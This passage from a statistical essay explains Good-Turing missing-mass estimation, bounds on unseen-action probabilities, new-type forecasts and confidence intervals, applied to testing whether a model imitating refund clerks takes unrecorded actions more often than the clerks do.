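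A shorter argument, which Painsky does not use, gives the same numbers. At most 1/T actions can have a probability of T or more, and each is missing with probability at most (1 − T)^n. The chance that any of them is missing is therefore at most (1 − T)^n/T. Setting this bound to 0.05 gives T = 0.0078 for n = 1,000 and T = 0.00099 for n = 10,000.

Painsky also shows that the limit can hardly be lowered without more information. If humans choose among 129 equally likely actions, each has a probability of 0.00775, and a record of 1,000 demonstrations misses at least one of them 5.2% of the time. A limit that depends only on the number of demonstrations therefore cannot be 0.00775 or lower and still hold with 95% confidence for every distribution of human actions.

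The list-based correction gives a lower limit than Painsky's for short lists. With 10,000 decisions, the two are equal at about 1,000 listed actions. With small samples, Painsky's limit is lower even for modest lists. In one of his examples, a New Zealand report of 58 new cancer cases among Māori women and girls under 30 included 37 of 75 listed cancer types. The list-based limit on the share of any missing type is 12.6%, and Painsky's is 8.9%. Painsky adds that there are many more than 75 types of cancer, so the list-based figure doesn't cover them all.

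### Decisions with several acts, and lower limits from a model

Painsky's argument needs each demonstration to belong to exactly one type. If a clerk refunds the money and deletes the record in the same decision, and the firm counts these as two separate acts, the probabilities no longer sum to one but to the average number of acts per decision. Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful limit can then depend on n alone, because that average could be arbitrarily large. Their limit estimates the average from the demonstrations, assuming that the acts occur independently of each other. If clerks perform three acts per decision on average, the limit rises only from 0.00099 to about 0.0011.

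Painsky's limit also doesn't depend on how the recorded decisions are divided among types, so it would be the same if all 10,000 fell into four types. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features*, consider such worst-case limits overly conservative and use the data to fit a model of how the probabilities of rare types fall off. One of their models has a parameter between 0 and 1 that is higher when there are more rare types. If the firm sets it to 0.73, the share of its 412 types that are singletons, and sets the model's other parameter near zero, their formula gives about 0.0006.

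That is lower than 0.00099, but it depends on the model being right about unrecorded actions. Colombi and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that their limits reach the stated confidence as the record grows, while Painsky's limit holds for a record of any size. The worst-case limit is easier to defend as evidence against an imitator.

### Applying the limits to an imitator

Painsky's theorem concerns only the human distribution, but it can also be used to check an imitator. If the imitator gives an unseen action a higher probability than the limit, the analyst can conclude, at the stated confidence, that it takes that action more often than humans do. The limit covers all unseen actions at once, so the analyst can search the imitator's output for the unseen action with the highest probability.

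Suppose none of the decisions on file are tenfold payments, but 0.4% of the imitator's decisions are. The human rate is below 0.099% with 95% confidence, so the imitator makes these payments at least four times as often as the clerks do. This assumes the analyst knows the imitator's rate accurately. An estimate from a small number of samples has its own margin of error.

Naming an action in advance makes the check more sensitive. If the imitator deletes customers' records in 0.05% of decisions, that rate exceeds the rule-of-three limit of 0.03% but not Painsky's limit of 0.099%. The firm can use the lower limit, and so call this overweighting, only because it named deletion before it saw the output.

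An imitator can also stay below both limits and still be badly wrong. It may give a probability of 0.0002 to an act that no clerk would perform. And because Painsky's limit applies to each action separately, an imitator could give 1,000 unseen actions a probability of 0.0005 each, half of its total probability, without exceeding the limit.

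## Estimating the total probability of all unseen actions

To catch an imitator that gives too much probability to unseen actions as a group, the firm needs an estimate of the missing mass, P(U).

### Leaving out one demonstration at a time

The most direct way to estimate how often clerks do something new is to hold some decisions back. The firm could define the seen set from 8,000 decisions and count how many of the other 2,000 fall outside it. But this would estimate how often clerks do something missing from a record of 8,000 decisions, which misses more than the full record does.

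Holding back one decision at a time avoids most of this loss. Take a decision out of the file and look for its type among the other 9,999. If the type isn't there, the decision was new relative to the rest. Then put it back and do the same with every other decision. A left-out decision is new exactly when its type occurs nowhere else in the file, which makes it a singleton. The share of left-out decisions that are new is therefore

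estimated P(U) = N1/n.

This is the Good-Turing estimate. For the firm, it is 300/10,000, or 3%, so about one decision in 33 should be of a type not among the 412.

To see why the estimate works, consider its average over all the records the clerks might have produced. A type is missing from n independent demonstrations with probability (1 − P(a))^n, so the average missing mass is

the sum of P(a)(1 − P(a))^n over all types.

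The same type occurs exactly once with probability nP(a)(1 − P(a))^(n−1), since any of the n demonstrations could be the one. Adding this over all types gives the average number of singletons, and dividing by n gives the average of the estimate:

the sum of P(a)(1 − P(a))^(n−1) over all types.

As Hsu points out, this is the average missing mass for n − 1 demonstrations. One more demonstration can shrink the missing mass but not increase it, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

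The excess is at most 1/n. Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves the sum of P(a) × [P(a)(1 − P(a))^(n−1)]. The bracketed part is 1/n times the probability that the type occurs exactly once, so it can't exceed 1/n. Because the P(a) add up to one, the whole sum is a weighted average of the bracketed parts, so it can't exceed 1/n either. For the firm, the excess is at most 0.01 percentage points. Chance variation in the number of singletons causes much more error, so the estimate needs error bars.

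The rule of three gave far too low an estimate for 10,000 equally likely actions and 1,000 demonstrations. In that case, about 905 of the demonstrations would be singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate would be about 90.5%, which matches the average missing mass.

The same reasoning works for part of the unseen set. Suppose the firm wants the total probability of unseen actions that pay the customer more than the purchase price. A left-out decision is a new action of this kind exactly when it is a singleton of this kind. If 12 of the 300 singletons pay more than the purchase price, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves that the probability of the unseen part of a category can be estimated at the same rate as the whole missing mass, with a mean squared error of order 1/n, provided the analyst fixes the category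 in advance.

Leaving out single decisions assumes that decisions are independent. To allow for habits particular to individual clerks, the firm would instead use the 5.2% estimate, which comes from leaving out all of a clerk's decisions together.

### Origin and general formula

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working to break the German Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. According to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Turing never published the theory but allowed Good to do so. Good's paper appeared in 1953.

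It covers types that the record does contain as well as those it doesn't. When an analyst leaves out one decision, its type occurs r times among the rest exactly when it occurs r + 1 times in the full file. There are (r + 1)N(r+1) such decisions, where N(r+1) is the number of types that occur r + 1 times. The total probability of all types seen r times is therefore about (r + 1)N(r+1)/n. Dividing by the number of those types gives an estimate for each one, which statisticians usually write as r*/n, with

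r* = (r + 1)N(r+1)/N(r).

The adjusted count r* replaces the observed count r. For the firm's file, the results are as follows.

| Occurrences in the file (r) | Number of types | Share of decisions on file | Good-Turing estimate of their total probability | Adjusted count (r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 0% | 3% | unknown |
| 1 | 300 | 3% | 1.2% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 60 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2 |

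An imitator that copied the observed frequencies would therefore give the singletons two and a half times as much probability as the clerks do. For example, one clerk sent a tube of glue, which gives an observed frequency of one in 10,000, but the estimated rate for such an act is 0.4 in 10,000.

The adjusted count for singletons also indicates how complete the record is. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, used it to test whether Chinese has a fixed list of nouns that take the plural suffix *men*. If the list were short enough for a sample to cover most of it, few nouns would occur only once, and the adjusted count would be above 1. In a sample with 683 such nouns it was 0.84, so they concluded that many more existed. The firm's figure of 0.4 is even stronger evidence that many actions remain unrecorded.

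The formula becomes erratic for larger counts. If none of the firm's common types occurs exactly five times, the formula gives types seen four times a probability of zero. If one does, types seen four times get an adjusted count of 5 × 1/10 = 0.5, less than the adjusted count for types seen three times.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces the irregular counts N(r) with a steadily falling curve. Gale and Sampson first spread each N(r) over the gap around r. If one type occurs 400 times, and the nearest frequencies at which any type occurs are 350 and 450, they treat this as 2/100 = 0.02 types at 400. They then plot these values against r on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line. They use the raw counts for the smallest r and switch to the smoothed ones once the two results no longer differ significantly. They then rescale the probabilities of the seen types to add up to 1 −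 N1/n. The missing mass needs no smoothing because it depends only on N1, which is usually the largest and most reliable of the counts.

### Tests on human writing

The best-known test of the method used newspaper text, where each pair of adjacent words corresponds to an action. In *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal* (1989), Church and Gale took 44 million words of Associated Press stories from 1988 and split the word pairs into two halves, assigning alternate pairs to each. They applied the formula to the first half and compared its predictions with the second.

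Church and Gale later published a fuller version with a random split, and Manning and Schütze (1999) reprint its figures in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*. The first half contained 2,018,046 singletons, so the formula predicted that about as many word pairs in the second half would be new. The actual number was 2,019,187, a difference of less than 0.1%. Both figures are about 9.2% of the 22 million pairs in each half. Manning and Schütze calculate that Laplace's add-one rule would have given the unseen pairs 46.5% of the probability.

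The predictions for pairs that did occur in the first half were almost as close.

| Occurrences in the first half | Predicted average in the second half | Actual average in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.446 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 4.22 | 4.21 |
| 9 | 8.25 | 8.26 |

These conditions are favourable, because with millions of singletons, chance hardly affects the estimate. The two halves also came from the same articles, so any writer's habits and any story's vocabulary appeared in both. Church and Gale chose this split because dividing the text into two half-years had given them "two quite different samples". Good agreement between alternate decisions in the firm's file would likewise be little evidence that the estimate works for new clerks or next year's decisions.

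Gale and Sampson also tested their smoothed version on artificial texts, where the true probabilities are known. They generated 20 texts of 100,000 words each, with different vocabularies and different mixtures of common and rare words, and looked at words that occurred between zero and ten times. The smoothed Good-Turing estimates were typically within about 15% of the true probabilities. Adding one-half to every count typically gave estimates that were off by a factor of three, even though Gale and Sampson gave that method the true vocabulary size.

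### How many new types to expect

The firm may also ask how many new types a longer series of decisions will bring. In the 1940s, after trapping butterflies in Malaya for two years, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked how many new species another two years would yield. He had caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. The statistician R. A. Fisher estimated the number by alternately adding and subtracting these counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75.

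Good and Toulmin generalised this in 1956 to further samples of any size. Let t be the number of further decisions divided by n. A type with a small probability p is missing from the first n decisions and present in the next tn with probability of about e^(−np) × (1 − e^(−tnp)). Writing the second factor as a power series gives

e^(−np) × [t(np) − t²(np)²/2 + t³(np)³/6 − …].

The probability that the type occurs exactly i times in the first n decisions is about e^(−np)(np)^i/i!. Adding over all types therefore turns each term of the series into the expected number of types that occur i times, which the observed counts estimate:

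expected new types ≈ tN1 − t²N2 + t³N3 − t⁴N4 + …

For another 10,000 decisions by the firm's clerks, t is 1 and the first four terms give 300 − 60 + 20 − 10 = 250. Each of the 22 common types adds 1 if its count is odd and subtracts 1 if it is even, and these mostly cancel. The firm should therefore expect about 250 new types, with a typical error of no more than about 26 if the decisions are independent.

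About 300 of those 10,000 decisions should fall outside the original 412 types, since the missing mass is 3%. They make up only 250 new types because some of the new actions will occur more than once.

The forecast can also be used to estimate how much a longer record would reduce the missing mass. If 10,000 further decisions bring 250 new types, the chance that a decision is of a new type averages 2.5% over those decisions. This chance starts at 3%, so it should end at about 2%. Doubling the record would therefore remove only about a third of the missing mass.

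These forecasts apply to a perfect imitator too. In 10,000 decisions, it should take about 300 unseen actions, spread over about 250 types. Even in 100 decisions, it has a 95% chance of doing at least one thing that no clerk on file has done. The firm therefore can't reject an imitator just for taking an unseen action. If the estimate of 3% is about right, the firm should be more suspicious of an imitator that makes 1,000 decisions and takes only actions of the 412 seen types.

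Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, proves that when the new sample is no larger than the old one, the Good-Toulmin forecast has a worst-case mean squared error at most (1 + t) times the lowest any estimator can achieve. Here t is the size of the new sample divided by that of the old one, so the factor is two when the sizes are equal. Eriksson also extends the guarantee to observations that arrive in groups of limited size, however the observations within a group depend on each other. This suits records in which whole days or episodes are independent but single actions aren't.

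### Forecasts far beyond the record

An imitator may make many more decisions than the clerks did, and the formula is then unreliable. For 20,000 further decisions, t is 2 and the first four terms are 600 − 240 + 160 − 160 = 360. But if one of the common types occurs ten times, its term is −2^10, or −1,024, which makes the forecast negative. A type that occurs 400 times adds a term with 121 digits. When t is above 1, the largest terms come from the most common types, which provide almost no information about new ones.

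Stopping after a few terms doesn't solve the problem. For the firm, stopping after one, two, three or four terms gives estimates of 600, 360, 520 and 360 new types, respectively. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) show in *Estimating the number of unseen species* that any fixed stopping point gives badly wrong results for some distributions. They instead choose the stopping point at random and average over the possible choices, because the errors at successive stopping points tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel.

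For the firm's 20,000 further decisions, the version they recommend amounts to tossing a fair coin four times and keeping as many terms as there are heads. The first term survives with probability 15/16, the second with 11/16, the third with 5/16 and the fourth with 1/16. The forecast is then

600 × 15/16 − 240 × 11/16 + 160 × 5/16 − 160 × 1/16 ≈ 438.

The common types no longer affect the forecast. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that such forecasts can work for t up to a multiple of log n, and that no method can go further for every distribution. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, so the firm is unlikely to get a reliable forecast for a million decisions without further assumptions. Even within this range, the guarantee limits the error only as a share of tn, the largest possible number of new types. With t = 2 and n = 10,000, ignoring an unknown constant, it allows an error of about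 1,000 types, more than twice the forecast itself. Eriksson proposes another estimator with much better worst-case guarantees for this middle range.

For longer forecasts, researchers assume that the number of types grows as a fixed power of the number of decisions. Eriksson estimates the power by the share of seen types that are singletons, which is 300/412, or 0.73, for the firm. If S is the number of types seen so far, the expected number of new ones is

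S × [(1 + t)^0.73 − 1].

With another 990,000 decisions, t is 99 and the forecast is about 11,400 new types. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption. If the clerks have only 2,000 possible responses, they can't produce more than 1,588 new types, however long they work.

### Improved estimators

Researchers have looked for better estimators of the missing mass than N1/n, and for better ways to estimate the probability of every type. An analyst needs only an estimate of the missing mass to check the total probability that the imitator gives to unseen actions.

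Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the average missing mass is almost exactly an alternating sum, which begins with the expected N1 divided by n and then subtracts the expected N2 divided by n(n − 1)/2. The difference between the average and the sum shrinks exponentially as n grows. For the firm, the second term is 60/49,995,000, so subtracting it to remove the bias lowers the estimate from 3% to 2.9999%. In their simulations, an estimator that used the whole sum had almost no bias but about the same mean squared error as Good-Turing, because nearly all the error came from chance variation.

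They then searched for an estimator with less of this variation. The average missing mass can be written in many equivalent ways, and each suggests a different estimator. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best candidates and keeps the improvements, to look for the one with the lowest estimated error on the sample at hand. In tests on six distributions with 100 types each, the selected estimators had on average 76% of Good-Turing's mean squared error with 50 observations, 79% with 100 and 87% with 200. With at least as many observations as types, they beat Good-Turing in 93% of runs. Since the mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, cutting it to 80% of its value has about the same effect as making the record 25% longer.

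The gain may be smaller for a record as long as the firm's. When Lee and Böhme estimated the probability that a random line from Shakespeare's plays belongs to a character missing from the sample, their method reduced the squared error by 29% with a sample of 100 lines but by only 2% with 500. An estimator tuned to one distribution can also do much worse on another. Another advantage of N1/n for checking an imitator is that the analyst can commit to it before seeing the data.

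Research on estimating the probabilities of all types explains why Good-Turing does so well. In *Competitive Distribution Estimation* (2015), Orlitsky and Suresh compared it with two idealized estimators. The first is given the full list of probabilities but not which type each belongs to. The second is given the true probability of every type but must assign the same probability to all types with the same count. They proved that a simple version of Good-Turing, which uses observed frequencies for common types, has a KL divergence within about 3/n^(1/3) of both estimators' for a sample of size n, however many types there are. In their simulations with 10,000 types, Good-Turing stayed close to the second estimator on all six distributions they tried. Laplace's rule did well when its uniform prior was correct but poorly on several other distributions.

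Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, prove that nonparametric maximum likelihood can come closer to the first rival than the usual Good-Turing variant does. This method treats the types' probabilities as draws from an unknown distribution and finds the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. It then gives each type the average probability that this distribution implies for its count. It needs no smoothing, and more frequent types always get higher probabilities. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its worst-case excess error falls as 1/n^(2/3), while the usual Good-Turing variant's falls no faster than 1/√n.

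The new method also did better than Good-Turing over a wide range of sample sizes on words from *Hamlet* and *The Fellowship of the Ring*, and on US census data. On artificial data with a few very common types and many rare ones, Good-Turing did better on small samples but worse on larger ones. Han and colleagues also fitted the distribution to *Hamlet* and applied it to samples from 38 other Shakespeare plays, beating Good-Turing on 32 of them. The fitted distribution did not carry over to Tolkien. The firm might likewise use one kind of request to learn how rare actions are distributed, then apply this to a similar kind with fewer decisions on file.

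These gains are in estimating the whole set of probabilities, and they should make little difference to the firm's 3% estimate. For an unseen type, the new method uses the Good-Turing formula with fitted counts in place of observed ones. When the fit is close, the total for all unseen types is again about N1/n. The method also requires the number of possible types, which the firm doesn't know.

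## Error bars and the number of demonstrations needed

The firm's estimate of 3% comes from a single record of 10,000 decisions. Another 10,000 by the same clerks would contain a different number of singletons and miss different actions, so error bars have to allow for variation in both the estimate and the missing mass.

### A guarantee for every distribution

McAllester and Schapire proved in 2000 that the Good-Turing estimate is probably close to the missing mass whatever the distribution, and McAllester and Ortiz published sharper inequalities in 2003. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, combine these results into one formula, which they use to relate a language model's rate of false statements to the share of facts that occur once in its training data. For n independent demonstrations and any γ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability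 at least 1 − γ:

|P(U) − N1/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

The proof adds up three sources of error.

1. **Bias.** On average, the estimate exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n.
2. **Variation in the missing mass.** The probability that P(U) lies more than ε above its average is at most e^(−nε²), and the same limit applies below the average.
3. **Variation in the estimate.** Replacing one demonstration changes N1 by at most two. For example, if the clerk who sent the tube of glue had instead copied another clerk's one-off response, two singletons would disappear. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that no single observation can change much, then implies that N1/n is more than ε from its average with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2).

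Allowing half of γ for each kind of variation gives errors of √(ln(4/γ)/n) and √2 · √(ln(4/γ)/n). Adding them gives a coefficient of 1 + √2, which is rounded up to 2.42.

For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and ln(4/γ) is 4.38. With the firm's 10,000 decisions, the total error is at most 5.1 percentage points, so an estimate of 3% means the true rate is between 0 and about 8%. With a million decisions, the error would be at most half a percentage point.

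The 2000 version was much weaker. For 10,000 demonstrations, its formula allows an error of 79 percentage points. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, consider it too wide for practical use.

### The typical error

The guarantee has to cover unlucky records from the least favourable distributions. The mean squared error instead describes how far off the estimate is on average over possible records. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large n it is close to the average of

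[2N2/n + (N1/n)(1 − N1/n)]/n,

where N2 is the number of types that occur exactly twice. Inserting the firm's counts gives (0.012 + 0.0291)/10,000, and the square root of this is 0.002. The typical error is therefore about 0.2 percentage points, one twenty-fifth of what the guarantee allows.

For the least favourable distribution, the mean squared error is about 0.608/n. *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass* (Acharya, Bao and colleagues) states this constant, and *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) proves it rigorously. With 10,000 demonstrations, the typical error in this worst case is 0.78 percentage points. The worst case occurs when humans choose among about 11,700 equally likely actions, about 43% of which are missing from the record. Skorski also gives a formula for when the analyst knows the maximum number of possible actions. If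 the firm knew that its clerks had at most 2,000 possible responses, the worst typical error would fall to 0.40 points.

No other estimator can do much better than Good-Turing in the worst case. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh proved that every estimator has a mean squared error of at least 0.25/n for some distribution, and Acharya and colleagues raised this lower bound to 0.570/n. For the firm, even the best possible estimator could therefore reduce the typical error in the worst case only from 0.78 points to 0.75.

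These figures are averages, so the error for a particular record can be larger. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error exceeds √20 times its typical size with probability at most 5%. In the worst case, this gives the firm an error bar of 3.5 percentage points, narrower than the 5.1 points from the general guarantee. This calculation ignores a remainder of order 1/n², which should be negligible for a record of this size. Above about 98% confidence, the general guarantee is narrower, because its width grows only with the square root of a logarithm as γ shrinks.

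### Intervals that use the counts

The general guarantee allows 5.1 points whether 3% or 50% of the decisions are singletons. Intervals that take the counts into account can be much narrower. Chang and colleagues compare several of these. If there are many singletons, the error is approximately normal and the 95% interval is

N1/n ± 1.96 × √(N1 + 2N2)/n.

For the firm, this is 3% ± 0.4 points. If √(N1 + 2N2) is below 2, Chang and colleagues recommend an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. With no singletons, that interval runs from zero to 3.7/n.

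Both intervals are approximate, and Chang and colleagues don't know of an exact one. In their simulations, switching between the two worked well for three families of distributions, including some for which no theorem guarantees that it works.

It worked less well on real text. Chang and colleagues took the tweets of two celebrities, split each person's words at random into two parts, and used one part to predict how many words in the other would be new. There were more new words than the interval allowed, even though the same person wrote both parts. They suggest this may be partly because some people and topics come up in a single tweet and never again. A clerk's private habits could cause a similar error in the firm's estimate.

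Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, prove a guarantee that uses the counts and still holds for every distribution. It applies when the number of demonstrations is itself random and follows a Poisson distribution, as it might if the firm filed every decision made in a fixed period. If K is the number of types seen, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ the missing mass is

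- at most N1/n + [√(6K ln(1/δ)) + 5 ln(1/δ)]/n, and
- at least N1/n − [√(2(N1 + 2N2) ln(1/δ)) + 4 ln(1/δ)]/n.

Here n is the expected number of demonstrations. With 412 types and 95% confidence, the interval is 2.2% to 4.3%. It is much narrower than the general guarantee because most of the firm's decisions fall into a few common types.

| Method | 95% interval for the firm | Conditions besides independent decisions |
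|---|---|---|
| General guarantee | 0% to 8.1% | None |
| Worst-case mean squared error and Chebyshev | 0% to 6.5% | Large record |
| Ben-Hamou and colleagues | 2.2% to 4.3% | Poisson number of decisions |
| Normal approximation | 2.6% to 3.4% | Many singletons; coverage only approximate |

All four intervals assume that decisions are independent. When the firm left out all of one clerk's decisions at a time, its estimate for a new clerk was 5.2%, which is outside both of the narrower intervals. The intervals account for chance variation but not for differences in clerks' habits, so a narrow interval can miss the rate for a new clerk.

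### Using fresh demonstrations

The firm can get exact error bars by collecting more decisions after it has fixed the seen set. This also fixes the unseen set U, so every fresh decision has the same probability, P(U), of falling in it. If the m fresh decisions are independent, the number that fall in U follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin, however the probability is divided among the unseen actions.

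Suppose 62 of 2,000 fresh decisions don't match any of the 412 types. The estimate of P(U) is then 3.1%, and the exact 95% interval is about 2.4% to 4.0%. The interval contains every value of P(U) that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count of 62 or more and at least a 2.5% chance of a count of 62 or fewer. The analysts must compare every decision with the original 412 types, so if two clerks take the same new action, both decisions count as new.

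The rule of three works here because fresh decisions can fall in U, although it failed for the whole unseen set on the original record. If none of 10,000 fresh decisions falls in U, P(U) is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. If the original 10,000 decisions had contained no singletons, the general guarantee would have given a limit of 0.051, about 170 times higher.

After the test, the firm may want to add newly observed types to the seen set. The upper limit would still hold, because removing types from U can only lower P(U), but the 3.1% estimate would be too high.

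If the firm can't collect more decisions, it has to hold some back from the 10,000 it has. This has three costs.

- **The seen set shrinks.** Suppose the firm holds back 2,000 decisions at random. A held-out decision is new if every other decision of its type is also held out. The probability of this is 1 for singletons, about 0.2 for types that occur twice, 0.04 for three times and 0.008 for four times. Weighting these by the number of decisions gives (300 + 24 + 2.4 + 0.3)/10,000, so the missing mass of the smaller record is about 3.3% instead of 3%.
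- **The interval is wider.** With 2,000 held-out decisions it spans about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the normal approximation on the full record.
- **The imitator has less to learn from.** It can train on only 8,000 decisions. If the firm later retrains it on all 10,000, the result is a different imitator, and there are no held-out decisions left to check it with.

Clerks' habits can also make the binomial interval too narrow. The firm can avoid this by taking one fresh decision from each of many clerks. If it has fewer clerks, it can calculate the share of each clerk's actions that are new and base the error bars on how much these shares differ.

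### Why no method works in relative terms for every distribution

An error of 0.4 percentage points is small compared with a missing mass of 3% but large compared with one of 0.1%. To claim that an imitator takes unseen actions twice as often as the clerks do, the firm needs to know P(U) to within a reasonable percentage of its own value. Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out that an absolute standard is too easy to meet in the long run. The missing mass shrinks towards zero as the record grows, so an estimator that always returns zero eventually has a tiny absolute error, even though its relative error stays at 100%.

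In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) prove that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, however long the record.

A record of fixed length can be too short to distinguish very different missing masses. Suppose the clerks at one firm do something other than issue a full refund once in 100 million decisions, and those at another firm once in 10 billion. A file of 10,000 decisions from either firm will almost certainly contain only full refunds. When both files do, the missing mass at the first firm is 100 times that at the second, but any estimator must produce the same estimate for both.

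A longer record would eventually distinguish these two firms. Mossel and Ohannessian's theorem shows something stronger, that for every estimator there is a single distribution on which the estimator keeps failing as the record grows. Their proof uses distributions in which the first action has probability 1/2 and the others come in pairs, with total probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. In each pair, one action has three quarters of the pair's probability and the other one quarter, but the analyst doesn't know which is which.

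At some record length for each pair, the record has a small but fixed probability of containing the first action of that pair and every action before it, but none after it. The missing mass then depends on which action of the pair is more likely, and its two possible values are in the ratio 7 to 5. The same record can arise in both cases, so the estimator must be wrong in at least one. Mossel and Ohannessian choose the order that makes the estimator fail, then repeat this with the next pair and a longer record. Together, these choices define one distribution.

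Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2021) give a shorter proof in *On consistent and rate optimal estimation of the missing mass*. They draw the distribution itself at random, using a standard method called the Dirichlet process. The missing mass then averages 1/(n + 1), with the same spread whatever the record contains. Nine times out of ten it lies between about 0.05/n and 3/n, and the ratio between these limits, nearly 60 to 1, doesn't shrink as n grows. Whatever the estimate, the missing mass is within 10% of it at most 22% of the time.

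Good-Turing does achieve low relative error if there are enough rare actions. Ben-Hamou and colleagues prove this for distributions where, as the record grows, the expected number of actions seen once increases without limit and the expected number seen twice stays below a fixed multiple of it. Power laws meet these conditions. They have a heavy tail of rare actions, with the probability of the jth most common action proportional to 1/j^s for some s above 1. Some distributions with lighter tails also meet the conditions.

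Geometric distributions, where each action is less likely than the one before by a constant factor, do not qualify. The expected number of singletons stays bounded, so even very long records may contain none. The estimate is then zero although the missing mass is not. This is awkward for the firm, because it would also hope to see few singletons before declaring that little is missing.

The firm's current record gives a more precise estimate. With 300 singletons, the standard error is √(N1 + 2N2)/N1, or 7%, of the estimate. But when the number of types grows as a power law, n^α, the relative error falls slowly, at a rate of n^(−α/2). Ayed and colleagues prove that no estimator can achieve a faster rate for all power laws. With the firm's estimated α of 0.73, halving the relative error would take almost seven times as many decisions.

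Knowing the form of the distribution can help. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the distribution is exactly geometric, an analyst can estimate its one parameter from the record and calculate the missing mass with a small relative error. The firm has no comparable formula for the probabilities of its clerks' rarest actions.

The theorem does not rule out upper limits. In the example of the two firms, 10,000 fresh decisions without a new action would support an upper limit of 0.0003, which would be correct for both firms. Fresh decisions can even give a relative error of about 10% for any distribution if the firm keeps the seen set fixed and continues until it has found about 100 new actions. But this takes about 100/P(U) decisions, a number the firm can't know in advance.

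### How many demonstrations a given limit needs

Certifying a limit here means showing with 95% confidence that the missing mass is below it. The seen set must first be large enough that the missing mass is actually below the limit. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, describes how the average missing mass depends on the tail of the distribution. With a fixed number of roughly equally likely actions, it eventually falls exponentially. With a geometric distribution, it falls in proportion to 1/n, and with a power law, in proportion to n^(1/s − 1), which can be very slow.

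If the firm's clerks follow a power law with 1/s = 0.73, the missing mass falls as n^(−0.27). Reducing it from 3% to 1% would take about 600,000 decisions, and reducing it to 0.1% would take about 3 billion. The forecast from the firm's counts suggested a faster fall over the next 10,000 decisions, so these numbers may be too high, but they show how much data a low missing mass can require.

The second requirement is enough demonstrations. The general guarantee's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so a limit ten times lower needs 100 times as many. With fresh demonstrations, it needs only ten times as many.

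The table gives the approximate number of demonstrations each method needs. The numbers for methods that use a single record apply to the most favourable outcome, a record without singletons. The numbers of fresh demonstrations do not include the demonstrations that define the seen set.

| Method and outcome | Below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guarantee, no singletons | 257,000 | 25.7 million | 257 billion |
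| Worst-case mean squared error and Chebyshev, no singletons | 122,000 | 12.2 million | 122 billion |
| Ben-Hamou and colleagues, no singletons among 412 types | 12,600 | 126,000 | 12.6 million |
| Poisson approximation, no singletons (not guaranteed) | 370 | 3,700 | 370,000 |
| Fresh demonstrations, none new | 300 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Fresh demonstrations, new actions at half the limit | 1,200 | 12,000 | 1.2 million |

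## Comparing the imitator's unseen mass with the human's

Of the firm's 2,000 fresh decisions, 62 fell outside the 412 seen types, so the estimate of P(U) is about 3.1%. To compare the imitator with the clerks, the firm also needs Q(U), measured using the same 412 types and the same kinds of request.

### Running the comparison

The following procedure is not a published protocol. It combines the earlier coding rules with the standard test for two proportions.

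1. Fix the coding and the seen set. Nobody adds types to the 412 during the comparison.
2. Collect 2,000 fresh requests and let clerks decide them as usual. Keep these decisions out of the imitator's training data.
3. Give the imitator the same 2,000 requests, with the same customer history and policy documents that the clerks had, and draw one decision for each.
4. Remove anything that shows who made a decision, shuffle all 4,000 and have people code them.
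5. Compare the shares that fall outside the seen set.

Using the same requests matters because a model's novelty depends on its prompt. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured how close in meaning the output of two families of small language models came to anything in their training data, then divided the result by the same measure for held-out human text. Output from one family, SmolLM, was about as close to the training data as the human text was when the models continued the first 1,000 tokens of human documents, and closer when they wrote without a prompt. An imitator sampled without real requests could therefore appear less inventive than it is when responding to them.

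Blind coding keeps coders from judging the imitator's actions differently from the clerks'. If coders mistake a share e of seen actions for new ones and a share f of new actions for seen ones, they will measure a true share s of new actions as e + s(1 − e − f). When e and f are the same for clerks and imitator, these mistakes shrink the measured difference between the two but can't create one. But if coders know which decisions came from the imitator and call an extra 1% of its seen actions new, its measured share rises by almost one percentage point.

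### Reading Q(U) from the imitator's probabilities

Some imitators make sampling unnecessary. If a program computes a probability for every response code on a fixed list, then for each request

Q(U) = 1 − the sum of Q(a) over the 412 seen types.

The firm can average this over the 2,000 requests. It should use the probabilities that apply when the program chooses, after any step that discards unlikely options.

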